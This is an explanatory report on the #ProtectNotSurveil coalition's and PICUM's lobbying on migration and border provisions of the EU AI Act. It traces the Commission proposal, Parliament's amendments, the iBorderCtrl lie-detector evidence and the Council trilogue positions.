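# PICUM and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition in the EU AI Act negotiations, 2023 to 2024

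## The AI Act, the coalition and its demands

#ProtectNotSurveil is a coalition of digital-rights, migrants'-rights and anti-racism groups that lobbied the European Union to ban or restrict artificial intelligence in migration and border control. One of its founders is PICUM, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants, a network of organisations that work for people without valid residence papers. The coalition's main target was the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament took up many of its demands in June 2023, and the final law of 2024 kept fewer of them.

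### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) divided uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Article 5 banned the practices at the top level. High-risk systems, most of which were listed by area in Annex III, stayed legal if they met requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Systems below that level carried either light duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, or none. The risk level therefore determined whether a border agency was banned from using a tool or could use it once it had passed certain checks.

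The European Commission defended this design as proportionate. It promised in its explanatory memorandum that the law would impose burdens only where a system was likely to pose high risks, to avoid holding back technology or raising the cost of selling it.

The Commission listed public authorities' use of polygraphs and emotion detection in migration as high-risk but did not include it in the bans. Alexandra Geese, a member of the European Parliament, described this as "classified high-risk, but allowed" and called it dystopian, GRC World Forums reported.

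The Commission was even more lenient with the EU's own migration databases. Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) describe six main systems in *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*. Eurodac holds asylum seekers' fingerprints and helps governments determine which country must handle a claim. The Schengen Information System holds alerts, including alerts on non-EU nationals whom border guards should turn away. ETIAS, which the EU was still building, would screen visa-exempt travellers before departure against a watch list and algorithmic risk profiles. Article 83 of the proposal exempted AI components of such databases if they entered service before the Act had applied for one year, unless a later change to the databases' founding laws significantly altered the components' design or purpose. The memorandum presents this exemption under the heading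 of consistency with existing law and gives no other reason there.

### How Parliament and the Council reach a position

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the directly elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, must both agree on them. Each first settles its own version. In Parliament, committees negotiate amendments and the full chamber then votes. The two most important committees for the AI Act were IMCO, which deals with the internal market, and LIBE, which deals with civil liberties. In the Council, the government holding the rotating presidency circulates compromise texts until enough governments can accept one. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November 2021, is one such text.

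Once the Council and Parliament each have a mandate, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed-door talks called trilogues. The Council approved its mandate in December 2022 and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023). In the first half of 2023, Parliament was therefore where lobbying could still change the text.

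### From a working group to a coalition

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, began coordinating a broad civil-society coalition on the AI Act in 2020, before the Commission had published its proposal. Sarah Chander, who helps steer #ProtectNotSurveil, recounts this history in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*. The wider coalition needed people to work specifically on migration, so it set up a group called "AI migration". The group built on Petra Molnar's research in *Technological Testing Grounds*, analysed known cases of harm, drafted joint amendments and lobbied together.

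The groups' early demands covered migration, though in looser terms than later ones. EDRi's *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called for a ban on AI in migration control that undermines the right to claim asylum. The *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) by Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, had a section on emotion recognition and AI polygraphs. In November 2021 the wider coalition issued a common statement, which appears in Statewatch's *Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* with 115 supporting organisations. The statement called for a ban on emotion recognition, a ban on profiling in immigration enforcement where this restricts the right to seek asylum, and the deletion of the Article 83 exemption.

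At that point the migration group still met ad hoc and had no fixed membership. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now gives two reasons for making it more formal. The first is that migration turned out to touch nearly every part of the Act, from transparency duties to the role of industry. The second is that EU policymakers and some people in the digital-rights field resisted, holding that "migration is not a digital rights issue" and not a priority for this law. Rodelli names nobody, and hers is one side's recollection from after the Act had passed, so it is hard to tell how widespread this attitude was. A case for it could be made from the proposal's legal basis, which was mainly the Commission's powers over the internal market, but the Commission also included migration tools in Annex III.

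PICUM was one of ten organisations that wrote the November 2021 statement, and the only one whose field was migration; the others worked on digital rights, disability, criminal justice or consumer standards. It was among the drafters again a year later, and its deputy director, Alyna Smith, sat in the coalition's core group. Smith emphasises most the time the members spent on a shared analysis, which let them link their demands to existing campaigns against biometric mass surveillance, predictive policing and exemptions for national security. The organisations wrote their texts jointly, so it is not possible to tell which wording was PICUM's.

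By the time of the interview, the coalition had 14 member organisations and three academics. The organisations included Amnesty International, the Border Violence Monitoring Network and the European Network Against Racism.

### The statement of December 2022

Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab at York University drafted the text that became the coalition's platform. Statewatch's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move* reproduces it in full, with a numbered list of 163 organisations and 29 individuals. Privacy International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* gives the combined total as "192 organisations". The figure of 163 is also slightly too high, because a Danish and a Mexican group are each listed twice.

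The drafters wanted Article 5 to prohibit four further practices:

- Forecasting tools, when authorities use them to "interdict, curtail and prevent migration". A prediction of where irregular crossings are likely allows states to stop people before they arrive, often with the help of countries outside the EU. People who need protection then never get the chance to ask for it, and may end up back in the danger they fled.
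- Automated risk assessment and profiling of people on the move (the coalition's term for migrants, asylum seekers and refugees). The drafters considered such systems inherently discriminatory, since they judge a person in advance on factors outside that person's control or on inferences from personal characteristics. They also saw a breach of the presumption of innocence, and a risk of unlawful detention.
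- Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, including AI lie detectors and software that picks out "suspicious" people by how they look. The statement calls lie detectors pseudo-scientific and warns that such tools can automate racial suspicion.
- Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, at borders and in and around detention facilities. Scanning whole border areas would deter people from seeking asylum and undermine the duty not to send them back to danger.

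The drafters also wanted three more uses added to the high-risk list. The first was biometric identification at close range, such as the mobile fingerprint scanners that police use for identity checks. They feared racial profiling, with officers treating skin colour as a sign of migration status. Because such checks happen inside the EU as well as at its borders, this demand was the closest to PICUM's own constituency. The second was AI for border surveillance, such as scanning drones and thermal cameras, which the drafters linked to violence and to pushbacks, in which authorities force people back across a border without examining their claim to protection. The third was AI that forecasts migration flows in general. Governments use these forecasts to plan reception places and staff, and a wrong forecast can leave people without access to an asylum procedure.

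The statement asked for Article 83 to apply the same rules to every high-risk system, including the databases. The databases were to have room for over 300 million records, and the EU was planning automated risk profiling of all visa and travel-authorisation applicants. The statement argued that exempting the databases would make the protection of people's rights depend on their migration status.

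The remaining demands concerned transparency and redress. Authorities would have to register their uses of AI in migration in a public EU database, including uses below the high-risk level. Affected people would gain the right to receive an explanation, to complain and to obtain a remedy, and public-interest organisations could act on their behalf. The stated reason for this was the imbalance of power between border authorities and the people subject to their decisions. The version that Privacy International published would also require authorities to carry out and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment before they deploy a high-risk system and while they use it.

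### iBorderCtrl

The statement criticised AI lie detectors without naming a product, but the EU had already funded one through the iBorderCtrl project, which received a research grant of €4.5 million. The project ran from September 2016 to August 2019, according to *i-BORDER Ctrl*, a page by KEMEA, one of the project partners.

The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, describes a two-stage check. Before the journey, a traveller from outside the EU would register online and answer questions from an animated border guard, while software looked for signs of lying. At the border, an officer with a portable unit would see the results along with those of document and face checks, and then decide. The developers hoped to shorten queues and reduce subjective errors by tired officers.

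*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of the lie detector on 32 volunteers, each of whom packed a suitcase. Fifteen told the truth about themselves and their luggage. The other seventeen received false identities, and an accomplice of the researchers hid a perfume box in each of their cases containing something forbidden: seeds, soap powder representing drugs, or a test tube representing a biohazard. Everyone then answered 13 questions, asked in a synthetic voice with a still picture of a guard. The software cut the video into one-second slices and coded 38 features in each, mostly eye and face movements. A neural network scored each slice between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive), and the average score over an answer determined how it was classified.

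The network was right about 97% of the time when it had trained on other slices from the same people. At a border, however, it would be used on strangers. To test this, the researchers held back one truthful and one deceptive volunteer, trained the network on the remaining thirty, and repeated this nine times with different pairs. Average accuracy fell to 75.55% for truthful people and 73.66% for deceptive ones. Individual results varied widely, with accuracy of 10% for one deceptive volunteer and 100% for several others. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that they had too little training data and an unbalanced sample, with only three women in the truthful group and four people of Asian or Arabic background in the deceptive one.

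Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, thought it very likely that the network had fitted itself to the quirks of a few dozen people. Their more damaging point holds even if the reported accuracy is right. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 travellers lie. The system catches about 37 of them, and it also flags about 232 of the 950 who tell the truth. The chance that a flagged traveller is lying is then

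(0.7366 × 0.05) / (0.7366 × 0.05 + 0.2445 × 0.95) ≈ 0.137,

or roughly one in seven. Nobody knows the true share of liars, and 5% is only an illustration, but the conclusion does not hang on it: one traveller in four would have to lie before a flag was as likely to be right as wrong. The project's defence is that a flag leads only to further questions from a human officer. That lowers the cost of a mistake for each traveller, though it does nothing about the number of mistakes or about who bears them.

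Border officers in Hungary, Latvia and Greece also took part in pilots. The final summary in CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System* reports that the work "validated the basic concept", without an accuracy figure. Airport Technology reported a complaint by Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, that the Commission was withholding the results on accuracy and bias; the Commission answered that iBorderCtrl was a research project. In September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice refused access to project documents on grounds of commercial interests, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?*

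### Why some demands were bans and others safeguards

O'Shea and colleagues expected more volunteers and a better-tuned network to improve their results. If they were right, the high-risk category suited lie detectors well, since its requirements on data and accuracy would have kept a weak system off the market until it improved. The coalition expected no such improvement and said that some systems pose a risk "which will never be fixed by technical means or procedural safeguards". Research on lie detection tends to support the coalition. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite meta-analyses in which judging deception from non-verbal behaviour did little better than chance, perhaps because honest people under questioning try as hard as liars to seem honest. A ban would also not have taken away any tool that border guards regularly used, since Yang and colleagues still found no lie or emotion detectors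 in regular use at EU borders in 2024.

The argument about forecasting tools has to be different, because a more accurate forecast could make matters worse. A government can use a precise prediction of arrivals on a stretch of coast to prepare beds and interpreters, or to send patrols to turn boats around. The coalition therefore demanded a ban where authorities use forecasts to stop people and safeguards where they use them to plan. In November 2021 the wider coalition had asked only for the safeguards. The weakness of this distinction is that the same software can serve both purposes, and an authority can describe its purpose as planning. iBorderCtrl included one module that forecast traveller flows to allocate staff and another that searched past data for patterns of illicit crossings.

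The statement's distinction between practices to ban and practices to classify as high-risk is harder to follow for surveillance. It says that drones and thermal cameras can facilitate illegal pushbacks, which is about as grave as anything it says of the practices it wants banned. But it asks only for high-risk status for these tools and does not explain why.

The coalition went public under its present name on 9 February 2023, when Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab launched the #ProtectNotSurveil website. The IMCO and LIBE committees were negotiating the list of bans that week. Access Now's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move* presented the committees with only the four prohibitions and did not mention the additions to the high-risk list, the databases or the rights of redress.

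## Winning amendments in the European Parliament

When the coalition launched its website in February 2023, members of the two committees had already tabled their amendments to the AI Act. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, put the number at 3,300 in the plenary debate of 13 June (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were the rapporteurs, the members who steer a law through Parliament. To produce one text, they and negotiators from the other political groups merged competing amendments into compromises that each covered one or more articles.

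The coalition therefore had to get its bans into a compromise. In the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), dated 8 May, Compromise 11 covered most of Article 5. If it passed, nearly all the individual amendments on the same points would "fall", or lapse without a vote. Committee members would then not vote separately on a ban that the negotiators had left out, so none of them would have to go on record against it.

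Members of the Greens, The Left, the Social Democrats and the liberal Renew group had all proposed additions to the list of bans, as had Rob Rooken of the right-wing ECR group. The voting list gives only names and numbers, so it does not show who sponsored the bans on migration profiling and forecasting. It lists live facial recognition as a separate compromise, 11A, so members who wanted exceptions for the police could vote against that part and still support the other bans.

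### The committee vote of 11 May

The committees adopted the whole text on 11 May by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The tally is a poor measure of sympathy for migrants. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes of 11 May 2023* (2023) lists four members of The Left among the seven votes against and the group's other two members as abstaining, while four members of the far-right ID group voted in favour. Cornelia Ernst of The Left, who voted against, told the plenary a month later that her group would accept no regulation that helped to perfect human-rights violations at the EU's external borders. Kateřina Konečná, also of The Left, voted against too, but she objected mainly to weak rules on AI in the workplace.

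This committee vote added the ban on emotion recognition, including its use in border management, to Parliament's position. In *AI Act*, a joint press release on the vote, PICUM and the Border Violence Monitoring Network (BVMN) welcomed a ban that "explicitly extends to the EU's borders". The full chamber confirmed the ban on 14 June. The amendment numbers below are from the June text, which the European Parliament (2024) published in the EU's Official Journal the following January.

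### How far the emotion-recognition ban reached

Amendment 226 prohibited the sale and use of AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. It moved border guards' use of such AI from high-risk to forbidden, as the coalition had asked.

The amendment did not mention asylum or visa procedures, although Parliament used a broader phrase, "migration, asylum and border control management", in amendments 736 and 737. An official who interviews an asylum seeker in a city office months after arrival is not obviously managing a border, and neither is a consular officer deciding on a visa. PICUM's own example of harm involved asylum decisions. It said that immigration authorities in some member states had tested emotion recognition to help decide who qualifies for protection. A court might have read "border management" broadly enough to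 cover these cases, but the wording did not require it to.

The amendments also left some doubt about what a system had to infer before the ban applied. Amendment 191 defined an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions, thoughts, states of mind or intentions". Amendment 226 did not use that term and referred only to emotions. The makers of iBorderCtrl's lie detector could have argued that the ban did not cover it because lying is not an emotion.

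Amendment 732 removed emotion detection from the high-risk list for migration but kept polygraphs, "insofar as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". Listing a tool as high-risk does not authorise it, and Article 5 is itself Union law, so a polygraph that infers emotions at a border would still have been illegal. But keeping polygraphs on the list makes sense only if some AI polygraphs remained legal elsewhere in migration control. These were most likely the ones used in asylum and visa interviews, and those whose makers say they measure something other than emotion.

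### Profiling and biometric identification

Amendment 224 banned AI that uses profiling, personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour to predict whether someone will commit a "criminal or administrative offence". The word "administrative" could have mattered a great deal to people on the move, because where national law treats irregular entry or stay as an offence, software that estimates who will overstay a visa is predicting an offence. PICUM thought the ban covered some of the algorithmic profiling used in migration, but far from all of it.

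Amendment 733, however, left assessments of "a risk of irregular immigration" on the high-risk list, along with security and health risks. Parliament had been more consistent about the police. After banning the prediction of offences, it used amendment 729 to delete the matching entry from the high-risk list for law enforcement. But it kept the migration entry and only widened it to cover EU agencies and anyone acting on an authority's behalf. A border authority could therefore have argued, with some force, that Parliament meant migration risk assessments to stay legal.

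Two other bans partly met the coalition's demands. Amendment 217 prohibited biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics. PICUM took this to include software that checks whether an asylum seeker's dialect matches the region they say they come from. The amendment lists no characteristics, but the European Parliament's summary *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives ethnic origin and citizenship status among its examples, which supports PICUM's reading.

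Amendments 220 to 223 banned live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. The Commission's ban had covered only law enforcement, with exceptions. Parliament removed both limits, so the ban applied to border guards as well as the police. It did not mention borders, and it would not cover the inside of a closed detention centre, which is not open to the public.

### Surveillance and forecasting as high-risk uses

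The coalition had asked for three additions to the high-risk list and got all of them. Amendment 736 added AI that monitors or processes data in border management to detect, recognise or identify people. Amendment 737 added AI that forecasts trends in migration and border crossings. PICUM also welcomed high-risk status for the handheld scanners that police use in identity checks. Its deputy director, Alyna Smith, said there was already evidence that these devices led to more discriminatory stops of both citizens and non-citizens.

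The press release gives a reason for treating surveillance as high-risk rather than banning it, which the coalition's December 2022 statement had not done. Hope Barker, BVMN's senior policy analyst, said that drones "are not inherently harmful" and should help rescuers find vulnerable groups. A ban would have removed that use too. She objected that authorities were using drones to locate groups and push them back illegally, often after violence. Since 2018, BVMN and its members had collected 38 testimonies in which witnesses described a drone before a pushback. These pushbacks affected 1,076 people. The testimonies are evidence that drones were present, but they do not establish that the drones used AI or that guards found the groups because of the drones.

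Smith called forecasting's new status good news but said that tools which could facilitate pushbacks "must be subject to bans without exceptions".

High-risk status had also become easier to avoid. Under the Commission's proposal, every system listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. Amendment 234 made this depend on whether the system posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Amendment 235 allowed a supplier who thought its system posed no such risk to notify the national supervisory authority, which had three months to object. Access Now warned in *Big wins, but gaps remain* that this could turn the Act into self-regulation. The warning was somewhat overstated, because Parliament had provided for official review and for fines on suppliers who misclassified a system and sold it before the authority's deadline for objecting. It applies most strongly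 to forecasting software. A supplier whose system predicts arrivals along a coast can easily say that it makes no decisions about individuals, but the coalition objected to what authorities do with such predictions.

### Databases, secrecy and redress

Amendment 686 replaced the Commission's exemption for AI in the EU's migration databases with a deadline. Operators of components already in service when the Act entered into force would have four years to comply, and newer components would follow the normal timetable. PICUM welcomed the principle but feared that legislators might use the four years to weaken the safeguards. Access Now wanted a much shorter period.

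Amendment 769 did less to reduce secrecy than it seems to. The Commission had proposed that suppliers of high-risk systems put their instructions for use in the public EU database, except for systems used in law enforcement and migration. Parliament deleted the whole entry, which removed the duty to publish along with the exception, so suppliers to border agencies would still not have had to publish their instructions.

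Neighbouring amendments increased transparency. Amendment 767 required a basic public explanation of each high-risk system's logic. Amendment 770 required deployers, the organisations using a system, to register its purpose, where and when they used it, who oversaw it, and a summary of its impact on fundamental rights. Neither amendment exempted migration authorities, but both applied only to high-risk systems, and the coalition had asked for a register of all AI in migration. Amendment 641 also kept a confidentiality rule. If disclosure would endanger public or national security, national authorities and the Commission had to consult the deployer and the authority that supplied confidential information about these systems before releasing it.

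Parliament came closer to the demands on redress. People could complain to a national authority and ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affected them. Benifei told the plenary that people would also have a right to a judicial remedy and to representation through collective action. Deployers would have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and public authorities would have to publish the results.

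### From the committee to the plenary

After the committee vote, the organisations agreed on what was missing but gave it different weight. PICUM first said that the committees had "overwhelmingly endorsed important protections", then regretted the lack of a ban on forecasting used to curtail migration. BVMN called for a separate ban on all algorithmic profiling in migration. EDRi's *EU Parliament sends a global message to protect human rights from AI* (2023) celebrated the limits on biometric surveillance but warned that Parliament was preparing a "panopticon at the EU border" unless it banned AI that facilitates pushbacks or discriminatory profiling. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now described the coming plenary vote as Parliament's last chance to ban such systems. The day before that vote, Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) called on members to ban racist and discriminatory profiling systems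 that target migrants and other marginalised groups.

Meanwhile, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, was trying to loosen the text. After losing its amendments on facial recognition in committee, it proposed narrower ones, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. These would have restored the Commission's exceptions for finding missing people, locating suspects in serious crimes and preventing terrorist attacks.

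Jeroen Lenaers argued the EPP's case by saying that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. Parliament's text did not provide for such an emergency. Amendment 227 let police search recorded footage only with judicial authorisation and in connection with a serious crime that had already taken place. Andreas Schwab added that countries with a history of terrorism had a national identity that deserved respect. Javier Zarzalejos complained that opponents invoked China to silence legitimate security concerns.

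Patrick Breyer, a Pirate member in the Greens' group, replied that courts always have thousands of people on wanted lists, so exceptions meant for emergencies would keep the cameras running all the time. He also claimed that up to 99% of the people such systems flag are innocent. Rooken expected the exceptions to spread from terrorists and missing children to other suspects. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens accused the EPP of also breaking a deal. Schwab rejected the charge, saying the group had asked for a separate vote from the start.

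The chamber rejected the EPP's amendments on 14 June and adopted the text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the adopted text was identical to the committees' version.

### Why the migration bans failed

Since the text did not change, the migration bans failed as well. *Big win for fundamental rights*, a response from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), says that members failed to support amendments against discriminatory risk assessment at borders and against the forecasting of migration. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists separate votes on three proposed additions to Article 5: amendment 772, amendment 773, and an identical pair numbered 776 and 790. It does not include their wording, sponsors or vote counts, so it does not show which were the migration bans or how close they came to passing.

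The proposed bans had at least some support outside the left. Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, asked colleagues in the debate to stop "heartless automated migration decision-making". The EPP members who argued for facial recognition spoke about children, terrorism and crime but did not discuss migration profiling, so their reasons for opposing these bans, if they did, can only be inferred. One possible objection was that a general ban on migration profiling would have outlawed the risk profiles that EU law already provided for in ETIAS, the travel-authorisation system.

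The way Parliament reached its compromise probably hurt the migration bans too. Lagodinsky told the EPP that members had to respect the agreement between the groups, and Benifei said much the same after the vote. Keeping to that agreement protected the emotion-recognition ban in plenary, but it also gave members who might have sympathised with the coalition a reason not to reopen the list of bans.

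Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) was harsher than the organisation's statement in May. Rodelli said that Parliament had drawn "a thick line between the haves and the have nots" and pointed to the lack of bans on AI in migration. This criticism was overstated, since the same press release welcomed the ban on emotion recognition in border management. It does fit profiling, because Parliament banned police from much of the profiling it allowed migration authorities to do. ECNL was more positive overall, partly because Parliament had not added a blanket exemption for national security.

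### How much the coalition influenced the result

Access Now said that the committees' text included safeguards that it and its coalition partners "have been advocating for". It was claiming that the safeguards matched the coalition's demands, which is easier to support than a claim that the coalition's lobbying caused the committees to include them.

There are several other explanations for the bans that passed. In 2021, well before #ProtectNotSurveil existed under that name, the EU's data-protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, jointly called for a ban on emotion recognition. Parliament's amendment 2 added a formal citation of their joint opinion, which shows that the demand had official backing but does not prove that the opinion changed any votes. EDRi credited the bans on biometric surveillance to Reclaim Your Face, a campaign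 of more than 80 groups whose aims partly overlapped with the coalition's. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* credited the political group itself with the fundamental-rights safeguards. Opposition to facial recognition also extended well beyond the coalition's natural allies. Members ranging from The Left to Rooken tabled ten identical amendments to delete the exception for missing children and other crime victims.

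The coalition's influence is more plausible in the less prominent parts of the text. Its three requests for the high-risk list and its objection to the database exemption were specialised, and Parliament acted on all four. The timing is consistent with this influence, because civil-society groups had been asking for safeguards on forecasting and an end to the exemption since November 2021. The inclusion of border management among the four settings where amendment 226 banned emotion recognition may also reflect the coalition's work, since a campaign concerned mainly with schools, workplaces or policing had little reason to insist on it. This evidence is circumstantial, as members such as Alexandra Geese had independently objected to the Commission's treatment of border lie detectors.

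The failures also suggest that the coalition needed wider support to win a majority. The bans that Parliament adopted on emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance protected EU citizens as well as migrants, and drew support from campaigns that had little to do with migration. The coalition did not find a majority for the bans on migration profiling and on forecasting for pushbacks, which would have protected almost nobody but people on the move.

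## Defending the amendments in the trilogues

After Parliament's vote on 14 June 2023, the coalition went from trying to add protections to the text to trying to stop governments from removing them. Members of Parliament had amended the text and voted on it in public, but the trilogues were closed, and outsiders usually saw drafts only when someone leaked them. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 10 July, is marked LIMITE, which restricts circulation, but the news service Table.Media put it online. Statewatch's *EU civil society calls for rights to be prioritised* described the secrecy as an extra barrier for groups that wanted a say.

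### The timetable

Spain held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the governments. Officials prepared the drafts in at least twenty technical meetings between July and late November, and the politicians met in five trilogues. CDT, a digital-rights organisation, took the dense calendar as a sign that the institutions wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections. The Council's note of 24 November is the source for the results of the first four trilogues.

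| Trilogue | Result | Civil-society appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June, just after the vote | Each side set out its priorities | |
| 18 July | Agreement on easier articles and most measures to support innovation | 12 July |
| 2–3 October | Agreement on more easy articles, but none on the high-risk list or the Act's scope | 19 and 28 September |
| 24 October | Agreement on how to decide whether a system is high-risk; bans and police exceptions still open | 23 October |
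| 6–8 December | Deal on the whole Act | 29 November, and 8 December during the talks |

Spain needed the other governments' permission for any concession, which it got from Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU. The ambassadors prepared a revised mandate on 14 July, according to the Council of the EU (2023), and changed it again on 29 September and 20 October. They approved the last version on 1 December, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reported. Appeals to governments had the best chance of working before one of these meetings, because afterwards the ambassadors' agreement bound Spain.

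### What the governments wanted

The Council's starting position, which ministers had adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022, kept AI for defence and national security outside the Act. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed this exclusion to the wishes of some member states. The position also exempted police and border authorities from the public register and left emotion recognition at borders as a high-risk use.

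Two other points directly affected people on the move. heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that border, immigration and asylum authorities would be allowed to use biometric identification on anyone who refused to identify themselves or could not prove who they were. The second group includes many of the undocumented people PICUM's members support. Border control areas would also not count as public spaces, so the ban on live facial recognition would not apply there.

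*Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* (Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, 2023) sets out the case for the Council's approach. In June 2021 some governments asked for a separate law on police AI, because the police have a special role in public security and EU data-protection law already has separate rules for them, but too few others agreed. The Council then added an exception to the duty to tell people that software is reading their emotions, since a suspect who knows this may change behaviour or evade justice. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas also feared that offenders would escape if police needed a judge's permission to search recorded footage, as Parliament demanded. The paper does not discuss migration, and these arguments, which all concern crime, apply poorly to asylum seekers, most of whom are not suspected of any offence.

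The fullest account of which country pressed for what appeared more than a year after the deal. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analysed more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings for the news organisation Investigate Europe. They report these positions:

- France told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence had to stay "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported it at a later meeting.
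- Greece demanded in late November 2023 that the ban on live biometric identification explicitly exclude prisons and border zones.
- Denmark said on 29 November, in the discussion of emotion recognition, that a ban should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia also criticised extending bans to law enforcement.
- Spain called predictive policing an important tool in October. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban a month later.
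- France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted the police to be able to use live facial recognition for more types of crime.

France also wanted to be able to search footage for people who showed a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. On 15 November it warned that companies might move to regions that gave less weight to fundamental rights.

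Greece's was the only one of these demands specifically about borders, and it defended something already in the 2022 position. The governments' other recorded arguments were about police work and national security, and border authorities benefited from exemptions justified mainly on those grounds. Maggiore and her colleagues were looking for governments that had weakened the Act, so their selection provides little information about those that wanted more protection. Germany had at least some doubts. Its minister said in December 2022 that there was "still room for improvement" and hoped the trilogues would take up German concerns, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act biometrics use*.

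### The Spanish package

Spain set out its proposed deal in the Council of the EU's note of 17 October. The Council would accept some of Parliament's new bans, the remaining practices would become high-risk, and the EU might monitor how member states used them. This offered Parliament nothing new on border lie detectors, because the Commission had already proposed high-risk status for them in 2021.

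One option in the note would still have kept part of the border ban, through a limited prohibition of emotion recognition in all four of Parliament's areas: policing, border management, work and education. It would have applied to tools aimed at individuals but not to the screening of crowds, with exemptions for medical, safety and "possibly beneficial" uses. Because it referred to uses listed in Annex III, it would probably have covered a product like iBorderCtrl. The other option limited the ban to work and education. By 24 November Spain was proposing only this narrower ban, explaining that member states had "very limited flexibilities" on prohibitions.

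Spain suggested accepting Parliament's entry in the high-risk list on detecting and identifying people at borders and dropping the one on forecasting migration. It reasoned that forecasting had a "negligible" effect on fundamental rights. Spain's note did not address the coalition's objection that authorities could use forecasts to stop people.

The offer on registration narrowed between the October and November notes. The October note gave two alternatives to the Council's full exemption. Police and border authorities could either enter limited information in the public register or register in a non-public part of it. The November note combined the two restrictions, so the authorities would enter limited information in a non-public database. AI in the EU migration databases would have until 2030 to comply, instead of Parliament's four years. Spain wanted a long transition to avoid jeopardising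 the databases' operation.

Spain did ask governments to compromise where it thought Parliament would otherwise refuse a deal. It called some form of fundamental rights impact assessment "absolutely necessary" for an agreement and proposed a light version. It also warned that Parliament would not accept the Council's wording on national security. In a note of 25 September, the Council of the EU had already asked whether governments could bring that clause closer to the Data Act, another recent EU law.

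The same September note contained the compromise on classifying high-risk systems that negotiators agreed to in principle a month later. Systems listed in Annex III would be high-risk by default, but a supplier could conclude from set criteria that its system posed no significant risk. It would have to document and register that conclusion, and authorities could check it. Governments shared responsibility for this exemption with Parliament, which, according to the note, wanted to give suppliers even more flexibility.

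### The appeals from July to November

PICUM contributed to this stage through joint statements. It was one of 13 organisations that drafted the wider civil society coalition's *EU Trilogues* (2023), which 150 organisations signed. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023) dates the statement to 12 July, two days before the ambassadors revised their mandate. The drafters wanted negotiators to reject the national-security exclusion, keep police and migration authorities in the public register and restore automatic high-risk status. They also repeated the demand for bans on migration profiling and on forecasting used to stop people. Parliament had not adopted either ban and the Council did not want them, so negotiators seeking a compromise had little reason to consider them.

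The next statement, the civil society coalition's *EU policymakers* (2023) of 19 September, was the best timed, because it came ten days before the ambassadors met. Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations* noted that negotiators would turn to the bans the following week. The statement had 115 signatories, including PICUM. EDRi and Access Now coordinated it, according to SOLIDAR's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, which also endorsed #ProtectNotSurveil. In an annex, the signatories responded to the Council's position article by article, asking among other things for border areas to count as public spaces, for migration databases to lose their exemption, and for drones and forecasting tools to stay on the high-risk list.

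On 28 September, more than 60 organisations sent a separate letter opposing the national-security exclusion and the loopholes in high-risk classification (European Civic Forum, *The AI Act must protect the Rule of Law*, 2023). The ambassadors met the next day.

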